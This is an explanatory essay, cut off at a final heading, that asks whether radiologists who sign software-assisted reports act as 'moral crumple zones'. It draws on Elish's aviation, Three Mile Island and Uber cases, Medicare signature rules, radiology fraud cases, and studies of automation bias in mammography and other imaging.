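# The signing physician as moral crumple zone: radiology sign-off and automated image reading

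## What is a moral crumple zone?

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over what the system did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish set out the term in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), borrowing the image from car design. The front end of a modern car folds up in a collision and absorbs the force, which protects the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame in a similar way, but this protects the technical system at the operator's expense.

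The idea now bears on medicine because radiologists, the physicians who interpret X-rays and scans, sign reports after software has helped read the images or write the text. It is unclear whether the signature makes them answerable for the reading or mainly shields the software's vendor and the hospital from blame. The concept is easiest to judge first in Elish's own cases, which involve a nuclear plant, an airliner and a test car.

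### Autopilots in court

Elish's concept grew out of a history of aviation. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, reviewed American cases and found little sign that courts had moved liability towards autopilot designers as autopilots took over more of the flying. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a jet airliner, and the court blamed the pilot for not switching on an autopilot that would have corrected for the turbulence. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), a passenger plane flew into a mountain. The plaintiff argued that the crew had accidentally turned off the autopilot with an unguarded switch. Bendix, which made the autopilot, won because its manual warned that this could happen.

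Such rulings rest on a federal regulation under which the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the aircraft's operation. Elish and Hwang concluded that the pilot, and through the pilot usually the airline, is responsible in almost every case, whether the pilot used the autopilot, left it off, used it wrongly, or acted on false information from it. They called the human in this position a "liability sponge".

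The record is more mixed than their title suggests. A passenger injured by a malfunctioning autopilot won a reversal on appeal against American Airlines, and a jury verdict against the aircraft maker Piper survived appeal because there was evidence that the autopilot had been on and had malfunctioned. Such evidence seldom survives a crash, which is part of the reason plaintiffs very rarely beat autopilot manufacturers, as aviation law experts told Elish and Hwang. They discussed a handful of cases and did not count outcomes, so their history shows a tendency but not its strength. They guessed that the tendency exists because pilot error is the most convenient explanation for everybody except the pilot.

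### Three Mile Island

The oldest of Elish's three main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, letting cooling water drain out. The backup supply could not reach the reactor because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed their position.

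The operators had to infer the water level from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, and one of its main recommendations concerned control room design, but its members still wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators' actions brought on and worsened the accident, but she objects that the account stops there. Managers had known for weeks that the pipe was giving trouble and had kept the plant running. They had also directed workers to test the valves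 in a way that cut corners to save time and money. The designers had given the operators no direct reading of the quantity they most needed. All of these people had more power over the conditions of the accident than the night-shift staff, but they appeared in far fewer headlines.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris entered a region of ice crystals, which blocked its Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft by raising the nose so steeply that the wings lose lift. One of the junior pilots kept pulling the nose up.

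Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, and the aircraft was high enough to recover. But the controls on an Airbus do not let one pilot feel what the other is doing, and for a time one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back. The wings' angle to the oncoming air then grew so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

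The crew formally had full control of the aircraft, and Elish writes that they should have had the knowledge and the time to recover. But she also describes how their jobs had changed. Two of the three pilots had done most of their flying in Airbuses, where a pilot mostly monitors, and research on automation has found that skills fade when a machine does the work. She also points to the rules for certifying autopilots. Under the American guidance she cites, which covers smaller aircraft than an A330, a pilot should have a set time to correct a malfunction, which is three seconds in cruise. An autopilot that hands over in time meets the standard, and whatever goes wrong afterwards counts as the human's failure.

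In their final report in 2012, French accident investigators named a combination of causes, including training and feedback from the aircraft's systems. American news outlets led their stories with the pilots. Further down, they reported that Airbus already knew about icing in the Pitot tubes and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft.

After Elish wrote about the crash, a trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France in April 2023. On 21 May 2026, after what Reuters described as a completely new trial (*Airbus, Air France guilty of corporate manslaughter over AF447 crash*, 2026), the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000. In *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the list of faults behind the verdict, the judges held that Airbus had underestimated the danger of the sensor failures, had been slow to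 inform airlines, and had not introduced a stall recovery procedure that would have let the crew react correctly. They faulted Air France for its pilots' training and for making too little of similar incidents that its crews had met in 2008 and 2009. They expressly rejected the defence that only the pilots' errors had caused the crash.

In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the French pilots' union SNPL, a civil party in the case, welcomed the ruling and repeated that it had always thought it unacceptable to blame the pilots alone. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court, so the conviction may not stand. The conviction does support Elish's reading of 2012, that the early story left out parties with real control. It also puts a limit on the concept, because blaming the pilots stopped protecting the two companies after almost seventeen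 years, at least in court.

### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver behind the wheel, was responsible for watching the road and the system and taking over in an emergency.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber's design ruled out emergency braking at that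 point and relied on Vasquez. Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. Managers could check on drivers through a camera in the car but rarely did, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed footage of Vasquez.

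Vasquez was looking down until about one second before the impact. Phone records showed that her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The investigators found that she would have had a clear view of Herzberg for all 5.6 seconds, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen it. They named her distraction as the probable cause. They listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight, and failure to guard against automation complacency, the loss of attention that develops when a machine usually gets things right.

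Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family, as Houck recounts in *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The felony could become a misdemeanor if she completed probation. At the hearing, described in LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers disputed that she had been watching the show and said she was looking at a work messaging program. One of them argued that Uber should share the blame for sending her out alone, and the prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

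Elish published before the investigators had finished, and their findings make this the hardest of her cases to fit to the concept. Vasquez had more usable control than the night shift at Three Mile Island, because she could see the road and could probably have prevented the crash by braking. The distribution of blame still fits the concept, since the investigators found failures by the driver, the company and a state agency, but only the driver faced a criminal court.

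### What the concept claims

Elish argues that blame is misplaced when an operator's share of it exceeds the operator's share of control. The operators in all three cases made serious mistakes, and she does not claim otherwise. Nor does she oppose automation, which she notes has made flying much safer.

A moral crumple zone can form without anyone intending it. In an early abstract, posted in the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, Elish described a human component "intended to bear" the penalties when a system fails. By 2019 she had changed the wording to say that the component "bears" them, "accidentally or intentionally". For example, regulators name the pilot as the final authority, engineers certify the autopilot as a separate piece of software, and reporters want a cause within days. Each of these is defensible alone, but together they leave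 the operator as the only part of the system that can officially have failed. For that reason, Elish says the term covers more than scapegoating.

Elish also says that some automated systems produce no crumple zone. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error was at fault, and the lawsuits went against the manufacturer. Technicians could learn of a malfunction only when patients reported pain. The public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiry, when the manufacturer had already been blamed. Elish infers that crumple zones tend to form right after a publicised accident. Her comparison also suggests that they need an operator who could see enough to look negligent.

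The concept's central weakness is that Elish offers no way to measure control, so two people who agree on every fact of the Tempe crash can still disagree about whether Vasquez's share of the blame was too large. Elish chose her cases, mostly from American press coverage, to illustrate a pattern, and she calls the concept a provocation. It is best used to ask whether a person's blame for an accident exceeded their control over it, a question that has to be answered from the details of each case.

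### Three meanings of "responsible"

Part of the trouble is that "responsible" can mean that someone caused a harm, has to answer for it, or has to pay for it.

Causation is a question of fact, and many parties can share it. The NTSB looks for causes and states that it does not assign fault or blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Causation alone can also decide a case. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the French court that acquitted the two companies in 2023 accepted that they had been imprudent but found no indisputable causal link to the crash. The appeal judges found an indirect but certain link and convicted both companies.

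Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision. Elish takes the word from Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote in 1996 about how computing can weaken it, for instance when so many people work on a product that no one seems to be in charge of it. People can answer well only for decisions they understood and could have made differently, so asking an operator to answer for a machine's hidden workings achieves little, even when the operator is willing.

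Liability is the legal duty to compensate, and a party can be liable without admitting or explaining anything. Air France paid €17,500 per victim in 2009 (DW, *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash*, 2026), long before any judge had ruled on its conduct. In Tempe, the company settled with the family and the driver faced the criminal charge. Elish says she is writing about public blame and leaving theories of legal liability aside, though she expects public blame to influence the law through press coverage and official reports. A person can therefore be a moral crumple zone without paying anything, if an employer or insurer pays and the public blames the person.

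A radiologist who signs a report prepared with software is a natural test case, because one person signs for work that several parties shaped. A vendor built the software. A hospital typically bought it and decided whether the software or the radiologist reads the image first and what the radiologist sees before signing. The signer may have had little say in either decision. Elish noticed a similar arrangement in cars, where Tesla proposed in 2015 that a driver would "sign off" on an automated lane change by clicking the turn signal. Yet a radiologist is better placed to catch an error than anyone in her three accidents. The image holds still, no alarm is sounding, and the radiologist has spent years learning to read such images without help, so a missed tumour may truly be the signer's own error. Unlike the Therac-25 technicians, who could not see what their machine had done, a radiologist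 can usually open the scan and look. Whether the signer is a real check or only a convenient person to blame depends on what the signature attests and how often a working radiologist can catch the software's errors.

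## What does a radiologist attest by signing a report?

A radiologist who signs a report adopts it as his or her own reading of the patient's images. How much assurance the signature gives depends on who did the earlier steps and what the signer looked at before signing.

### From image to final report

A technologist takes the images, which go into a digital archive called a PACS. A radiologist opens them there, compares them with any earlier scans and dictates what they show. Speech recognition software or a typist turns the dictation into text, and the radiologist proofreads it, corrects it and signs. The *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, a guideline from the American College of Radiology, the main US professional society in the field, allows radiologists to sign electronically or with a rubber stamp, as long as access to the device is secure.

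Often someone other than the signing radiologist writes the first version of a report, in teaching hospitals usually a resident, a physician still training in the specialty. ACGME, which accredits American residency programmes, sets out two ways of supervising this work in *Supervision Definitions Applied in Radiology*. In the stricter one, the report reaches the patient's record only when a senior radiologist finalises it, which ACGME considers ideal for the first two years of training. In the looser one, the resident releases a reading before the senior radiologist's final review, but that radiologist stays immediately available for questions. University of Toledo hospital policy (2023), for example, recognises that residents on call often have to give a preliminary interpretation, which they record for a senior radiologist to review.

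A preliminary report lets treating doctors act at once. The College warns that it will very likely be incomplete, and asks hospitals to label it as preliminary and keep it, because doctors may already have based decisions on it. If the final reading differs significantly, the radiologist should make sure the treating doctor knows and note this in the final report.

Signing turns the text into the official interpretation, which the College expects for every examination and regards as the definitive record of the result. In the United States, the signed version also supports the radiologist's bill to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. Signing makes one named physician responsible for the content, including any part that somebody else wrote.

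The preliminary reader can still be held liable, though. AuntMinnie's *Teleradiology misread lawsuit results in over $15M jury award* describes a lawsuit over a remote radiologist's preliminary report, which noted only "degenerative changes". According to the lawyers for the patient's estate, an emergency physician relied on that report to remove the patient's neck collar. Within hours the patient was quadriplegic, and he died nearly three years later. The final report reached a different conclusion, but the jury awarded more than $15 million against the preliminary reader and the company that employed him.

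### What has to lie behind the signature

Professional standards on signing deal largely with who is named on the report and how it is worded. Under the Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025), the reporting radiologist should authenticate the final report whenever possible, and if one radiologist dictated it and another signed it, the report should make this clear. The American College of Radiology asks for proofreading. These provisions are sensible, but a radiologist could meet them without opening the scan.

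Medicare has had to be more exact, because in a teaching hospital it needs to know whether it is paying a senior physician for work that a trainee did alone. The regulation, 42 CFR 415.180, allows payment for reading a scan if a physician other than a resident performed or reviewed the interpretation, but it leaves open what counts as a review. In *Teaching Physician Services* (2011), an update to its claims manual, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, told its contractors that it does not pay if the teaching physician "only countersigns the resident's interpretation".

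UTHealth, a Texas university, gives its doctors guidance titled *Teaching Physician Attestations*. According to this guidance, if the teaching physician's signature is the only one on the report, Medicare assumes that he or she personally did the reading. If a resident prepared and signed the report, the teaching physician has to state that he or she personally reviewed both the image and the resident's interpretation, and then either agree with the findings or edit them. UTHealth's model sentence mentions the scan before the resident's reading.

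The same manual's rules for bedside visits show the reasoning behind the rule most clearly. CMS rejects a signature alone, or a note such as "Seen and agree" followed by a signature, because neither shows whether the teaching physician was present, examined the patient or had any part in the plan. CMS wants evidence that the signer had his or her own grounds for agreeing with the resident.

The regulation also makes an exception for training sites outside metropolitan areas, where a resident may perform the interpretation while the teaching physician takes part by live video. The record must show how far the physician participated, so even there a signature alone does not qualify for Medicare payment.

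The Medicare rule is a limited guide to what a signature means. It governs payment, so a physician who breaks it loses the fee and may face a fraud case if the billing was knowingly false. It does not determine whether missing a tumour was negligent. The College likewise cautions that its own guideline is educational and does not set the standard of care, the measure of reasonable practice in a malpractice suit. The Medicare rule also sets no minimum viewing time and does not require the physician to look at the scan before reading the resident's draft. It covers residents, not software, but its principle that a signature on someone else's reading must rest on the signer's own look at the images carries over.

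Commenting on a 2024 fraud settlement, the law firm Reed Smith advised that the radiologist who gives the official interpretation must always read the images independently and "independently prepare their own report". Taken literally, this would forbid radiologists to edit anyone's draft, as those at teaching hospitals do every day with Medicare's approval. In the same case, the government expected only that the signing radiologists independently review the images, read the draft and make any necessary changes. An AI-drafted report can meet the government's standard but could hardly meet Reed Smith's.

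### The case of Rajashakher Reddy

Reddy, a board-certified radiologist, owned an Atlanta company that read scans remotely for hospitals and clinics and issued as many as 1,500 to 2,000 reports a day. Technicians called radiology practice assistants, who were not qualified to diagnose, looked at many of the images first and drafted reports. According to the accusation, as summarised in AuntMinnie's *Teleradiology firm RSI hit with ghosting-related charges*, Reddy should then have checked the images himself, edited the draft if necessary and submitted it under his electronic signature. The U.S. Department of Justice (2009) announced an indictment alleging that he had signed thousands of reports without looking at the films and had sometimes told staff to sign for him.

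At the 2011 trial, prosecutors relied on the company's computer records. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011), Reddy signed more than 70,000 reports in eight months, nearly 290 a day if he took no days off, but viewed images fewer than 5,900 times. Some reports went out under his name while he was on aircraft without internet access. Prosecutors also said that after a subpoena he had employees destroy the access records and fabricate new ones. The jury convicted him on 20 counts of wire fraud, seven of mail fraud, four of health care fraud and one of falsifying records, and acquitted him on five other wire fraud counts. The judge sentenced him to four and a half years in prison, a $15,000 fine and $919,000 in restitution.

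On 16 August 2013, in *United States v. Reddy* (2013), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated all of the convictions and ordered a retrial because the trial judge had wrongly excluded the defence's main expert. The judges called the government's circumstantial evidence strong, but Reddy had a coherent answer. He said that he had done the work and that the logs had missed it. The logs recorded views through the company's central server in Atlanta but not through the servers at client hospitals, where Reddy said he had spent much of his time. The company's IT director, a prosecution witness, called the logs "junk". The logs showed another of the company's physicians, who had worked on site at the same hospital, viewing 64 images against roughly 7,077 reports.

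One technician remembered 4 July 2007, when he and Reddy set a company record. The logs showed that Reddy viewed 26 images and issued 253 reports that day. The technician called the 26 figure ridiculous because Reddy had been "in his ear" all day with feedback on the drafts. Other employees testified that Reddy signed reports so fast that he seemed not to open the images. The defence replied that the typist returned his dictated reports in large batches, so an onlooker would naturally see him sign one after another.

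The excluded expert, radiologist Benjamin Sacks, had compared 1,060 of the reports with their images and agreed with 1,053. His sample had weaknesses, since he picked the cases himself from computer-generated batches of fifty and only 336 fell within the period of the alleged fraud. The appeals court thought the jury should have heard him anyway, because a long run of accurate reports made it more likely that a radiologist had read the scans.

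This case shows more clearly than the Medicare manual what the signature attests. The government had no evidence that a misread image had harmed any patient, and it needed none, because it charged Reddy with claiming to have reviewed images when he had not. The judges noted in a footnote that there could be no fraud if he had reviewed the images and made the diagnoses as promised. Whether a signature is honest therefore does not depend on whether the report is correct.

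Software weakens the kind of evidence that Sacks offered. His argument worked because nobody expected technicians to get tens of thousands of readings right by themselves. If a program is accurate on most scans, a run of correct reports is weak evidence that the person who signed them looked at the images. That leaves the viewing record, and the fight over Reddy's logs shows why a hospital needs reliable ones before a dispute begins.

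If the prosecution had proved its account, Reddy would have been the opposite of a moral crumple zone, because his control would have matched his blame. He owned the company, hired technicians at a fraction of a radiologist's pay, and could have opened any scan he signed for. But a court vacated the verdict, so a firmer example is a company that admitted to empty signatures.

### The Radiology Group settlement

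In March 2024 The Radiology Group, another remote-reading company in Atlanta, and its chief executive, Anand Lalaji, agreed to pay $3.1 million to settle a suit under the False Claims Act, which prohibits knowingly billing the US government for things it does not owe. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Announces $3.1 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Radiology Company*, contractors in India, who were not licensed to practise in the United States, read the scans first and drafted the reports. American radiologists then had to review the images separately, correct the draft and sign. The settlement agreement, which the department published, describes the signing radiologist as the person "responsible for the Interpretation Report's content".

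The company and Lalaji admitted that one of these radiologists, identified only as "Radiologist A", repeatedly approved drafts without reviewing the relevant images or meaningfully reviewing the report. They also admitted failing to ensure that their radiologists checked the drafts properly. The government's complaint also alleged that Radiologist A had signed more than 100,000 reports and had often approved drafts on CT scans, which commonly contain hundreds of images each, in under 30 seconds.

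The agreement made the signer responsible for what the report contained, but the company and its chief executive paid, and the announcement did not name the radiologist. That seems right for a suit about false bills, since the owners ran the system and submitted the claims. It also shows that the signer need not take all of the blame when investigators look at how an organisation produced the signature. The company's bills also often listed Lalaji or his co-owner as the doctor who did the reading when neither had.

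### Four sign-off arrangements

The same question arises when a program replaces the contractors in India, but software can enter the process at several points. Four sign-off arrangements cover most of the ways hospitals use it, and they differ in what the radiologist has seen before forming an opinion.

**Arrangement (a): the radiologist reads first.** The radiologist examines the scan and forms an opinion before seeing the software's result, then keeps or changes that opinion before signing. The signature therefore covers an independent reading and a decision about whether the software's result should alter it. If the system saves the first opinion, anyone reviewing the case later can see it. Breast cancer screening software from the German company Vara has a "safety net" that works this way. When a radiologist has judged a mammogram normal and the software rates it highly suspicious, an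 alert prompts the radiologist to look again. The same software also labels some mammograms as normal before anyone opens them, so one product can belong to more than one arrangement.

**In arrangement (b), the software analyses the scan before the radiologist opens it**, and its marks or scores are on the screen, or a click away, during the reading. Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, assists radiologists with mammograms this way, marking suspicious areas and scoring them. The radiologist still looks at the images and writes the report, so the signature meets the test that Medicare applies to a resident's work. But the radiologist can no longer attest to an opinion formed without the machine, and a later reviewer cannot separate what the radiologist saw from what the software pointed out. How much this matters depends on how much the marks influence experienced radiologists.

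**Arrangement (c): the radiologist edits and signs an AI-drafted report.** The program interprets the scan and writes the draft. The radiologist opens the images and the draft together, changes what seems wrong and signs. Northwestern Medicine, a Chicago-area hospital system, had built such a tool for X-rays by 2025. This arrangement is the closest parallel to the two Atlanta companies, with software in place of the technicians or the overseas contractors. The finished report may look the same whether the radiologist studies the images and corrects the draft, as The Radiology Group's radiologists had to do, or reads only the text and signs, as Radiologist A did.

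The College's guideline fits awkwardly with AI drafting. It bars technologists, nurses and other non-physicians from interpreting images, even in a draft that only the radiologist will see, because it defines an interpretation by its content and the intellectual work behind it. Sonographers and other staff who acquire images may pass on what they observed while doing so, but little more. The College wrote these passages about people, so they do not settle what a program may draft. Still, a hospital can now use software to draft a chest X-ray report that it could not properly ask a technologist to draft. In both cases, the radiologist's signature has to make up for the drafter not being a physician.

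**Arrangement (d): the software clears scans as normal.** The program identifies scans in which it finds nothing wrong. A physician signs the reports on those scans in bulk, or nobody signs them, and radiologists read the rest. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, obtained European certification in 2022 to issue reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. A human reads any X-ray that the software cannot assess confidently.

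The two versions of (d) differ in what they imply about a physician's involvement. When a report openly comes from software, a patient or treating doctor who reads it can know that no radiologist has looked at the scan. A bulk signature puts a physician's name on reports for scans that the physician may never have opened. If a report presents that physician as the reader, signing it repeats the conduct that The Radiology Group admitted to, however accurate the software is. A bulk signature could be honest if the report stated what the physician had done, for instance that he or she had checked a sample of the cleared scans or approved the program for this type of X-ray.

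## Can the signer catch the software's mistakes?

A signer who cannot detect an error cannot prevent it, so control is the first thing to test when someone blames a radiologist for a misread scan. Radiologists formally have a lot of control because they can open the images and disagree with the software, but in practice their control depends on how often they notice its mistakes. Researchers can measure this by giving radiologists scans with established diagnoses, along with software results that are wrong for some of them.

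Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence points against it, distinguishes two kinds of error. An omission error means missing something that the automation failed to flag, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked. A commission error means abandoning a correct judgement for a wrong automated cue, as when a radiologist reports disease because the software marked healthy tissue. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), whose tests were on AI agents, takes these definitions from that research.

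The software's omissions should be harder to catch than its false marks. A radiologist can check a false mark by inspecting one spot, but finding an unmarked tumour takes the same full search as reading the image without software.

The problem is older than modern AI. In the late 1990s, American clinics began buying computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. As Roy and colleagues recount, Povyakalo and colleagues found that CAD raised sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers catch, by 1.6 percentage points among the weakest readers but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six strongest. An average over all readers would have hidden this difference. Fenton and colleagues found that mammography across a large population was less accurate with CAD than without it.

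### The 2023 mammography experiment

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers simulated an AI system that suggested a category for each mammogram, and the radiologists believed it was a new product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

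When the software's suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced group got 19.8% right, the moderately experienced group 24.8% and the very experienced group 45.5%. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

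These figures do not carry over to a hospital because the system was simulated, as *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out. The 30% error rate also came right after ten correct suggestions in a row, a sequence designed to catch people out. And the experiment compared mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, so it cannot show how the same radiologists would have rated the 12 with wrong suggestions if they had seen no suggestion. It does establish that having the image on the screen is not enough, since the very experienced radiologists could see everything they needed and were still wrong on those 12 more often than right.

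### Cancers that the software did not flag

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing comparison. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, read the same 60 with Lunit, a commercial program. The researchers deliberately included 14 mammograms in which the program had missed the cancer and another 14 in which it had flagged something harmless.

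On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the median reader's sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the software, a drop of nearly half. This is very direct evidence that the software led readers to miss cancers they would otherwise have found, though it rests on only 14 mammograms.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with the software and 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers took this as a sign that readers searched less when the program failed to mark the right area. But the change in gaze is small next to the change in detection, so some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes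 an earlier eye-tracking study in which radiologists with AI support looked longer at the flagged areas and less at the rest of the breast. The study's lead researcher, Jessie Gommers, presented this as a benefit, and it probably is one where the flags are right.

Taib's team called the work a pilot and asked for caution. Every reader read the images unaided first, the team tested only one vendor's program, and the readers had little experience working with AI. The order of the rounds is less worrying than it seems, because seeing the same images a second time should have helped the readers.

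The signer does not decide which areas the program leaves unmarked. In this experiment, the program marked every area with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. A higher threshold would have left more cancers unmarked, and a lower one would have produced more false marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers want vendors to set thresholds that minimize missed cancers without adding marks, because readers took 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none. Meeting one of these requests makes the other harder to meet unless the program itself improves.

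Hospital records are more reassuring. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a large academic health system that introduced software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Radiologists there read 62,915 scans with the software running. When it flagged a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert.

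When the software found no clot, radiologists agreed about 97% of the time. This is weak evidence of deference, because most of these patients had no clot. In 1.6% of all scans, a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged. These made up about 15% of all the clots the radiologists reported, so the radiologists were still looking for clots themselves. The number of clots that both missed is unknown, because the study compares the radiologists' reports with the software's output and has no independent check of the scans.

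### False flags

Taib's readers had less trouble with false flags. On the 14 healthy mammograms that the program had wrongly marked, the median reader correctly cleared 21% without the software and 39% with it. Hall concluded that radiologists handle false flags well. That is generous, because even with the software the median reader wanted to recall about 60% of these healthy women for more tests. The images seem to have looked suspicious to everybody. On one of them, six of the ten readers marked a false finding without the software and only two did with it. The software had scored its marks there between 10% and 35%, and the low scores may have reassured the readers.

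*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a stronger bias, but only in some readers. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI marks for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery. Where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when working alone, but in only seven with the false mark in view. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

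In the pulmonary embolism records, radiologists rejected about 30% of the software's flags in the first year and about 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main explanations. Radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking so hard. The records cannot show which is right because both would produce the same reports. Rejection rates also varied widely between radiologists, with some rejecting half of the flags and others accepting nearly all of them.

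### Do experience, explanations or reading first help?

Experience helps against false flags, as both the mammography and aneurysm experiments showed, but it helps much less against omissions. Taib's veteran readers still missed cancers they had found unaided. In the hospital records, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no clear link between radiologists' years since medical school and how often they agreed with the software.

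Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, led a study that tested all three remedies. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three phases, first alone, then with AI advice, and finally with AI advice plus heatmaps, coloured overlays that show which parts of the image most influenced the program. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category without telling the radiologists. In half of these altered cases the radiologist saw the advice before deciding, and in the other half only after an initial reading.

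Reading first made little difference to how often radiologists followed wrong advice. They followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it at the start, and revised their answer towards it in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they had already formed an opinion. This weakens the case for the field's most popular sign-off safeguard, in which the radiologist reads before the software's result appears. Heatmaps helped more, and with them the two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. The two least experienced radiologists improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0% when the advice came first.

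The heatmap result is tentative. The heatmap phase always came last, so some of the gain may come from practice with the same 200 images, and each experience group had only two people. An earlier experiment led by Jabbour, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, found no clear benefit from explanations. Clinicians given systematically biased AI predictions were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that chance could explain. Even Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing, and wants radiologists to treat it as a reason to look again.

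Pesapane also still recommends reading the image before seeing the software's output, calling this the cheapest protection available. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026) notes that radiologists who see the marks afterwards can first make a normal systematic search, while marks shown from the start may change the search itself. This matters most for omissions, which Pesapane's experiment did not separate from other wrong ratings. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays committed to an answer before any AI feedback. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a 9.6-point fall among students. So reading first does not stop people from abandoning correct answers, but it leaves a record of the first answer that shows when they do.

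AI can make a signer more confident in a reading without changing the rating or revealing anything new. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents read the images before seeing the AI's result, then explained why they had changed their assessments. When they changed the rating, the AI had sometimes drawn attention to a finding they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI over their own judgement.

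Dratsch suggested accountability as another remedy. He told the Radiological Society of North America, which publishes *Radiology*, that people who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias. If so, signing may make radiologists more careful, and laboratory studies, where no patient is waiting for the result, may exaggerate how easily software sways them. But laboratory readers also have no queue of unread scans, which could make the studies understate the effect.

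Asking radiologists would not settle whether they can catch the software's mistakes. Those who tried *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), a program that analyses CT scans and writes reports, gave a low rating to the statement that it had found something they had initially missed. They explained that their own careful first review had missed nothing. They may have been right, but people do not notice automation bias in themselves.

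### Checking an AI-drafted report

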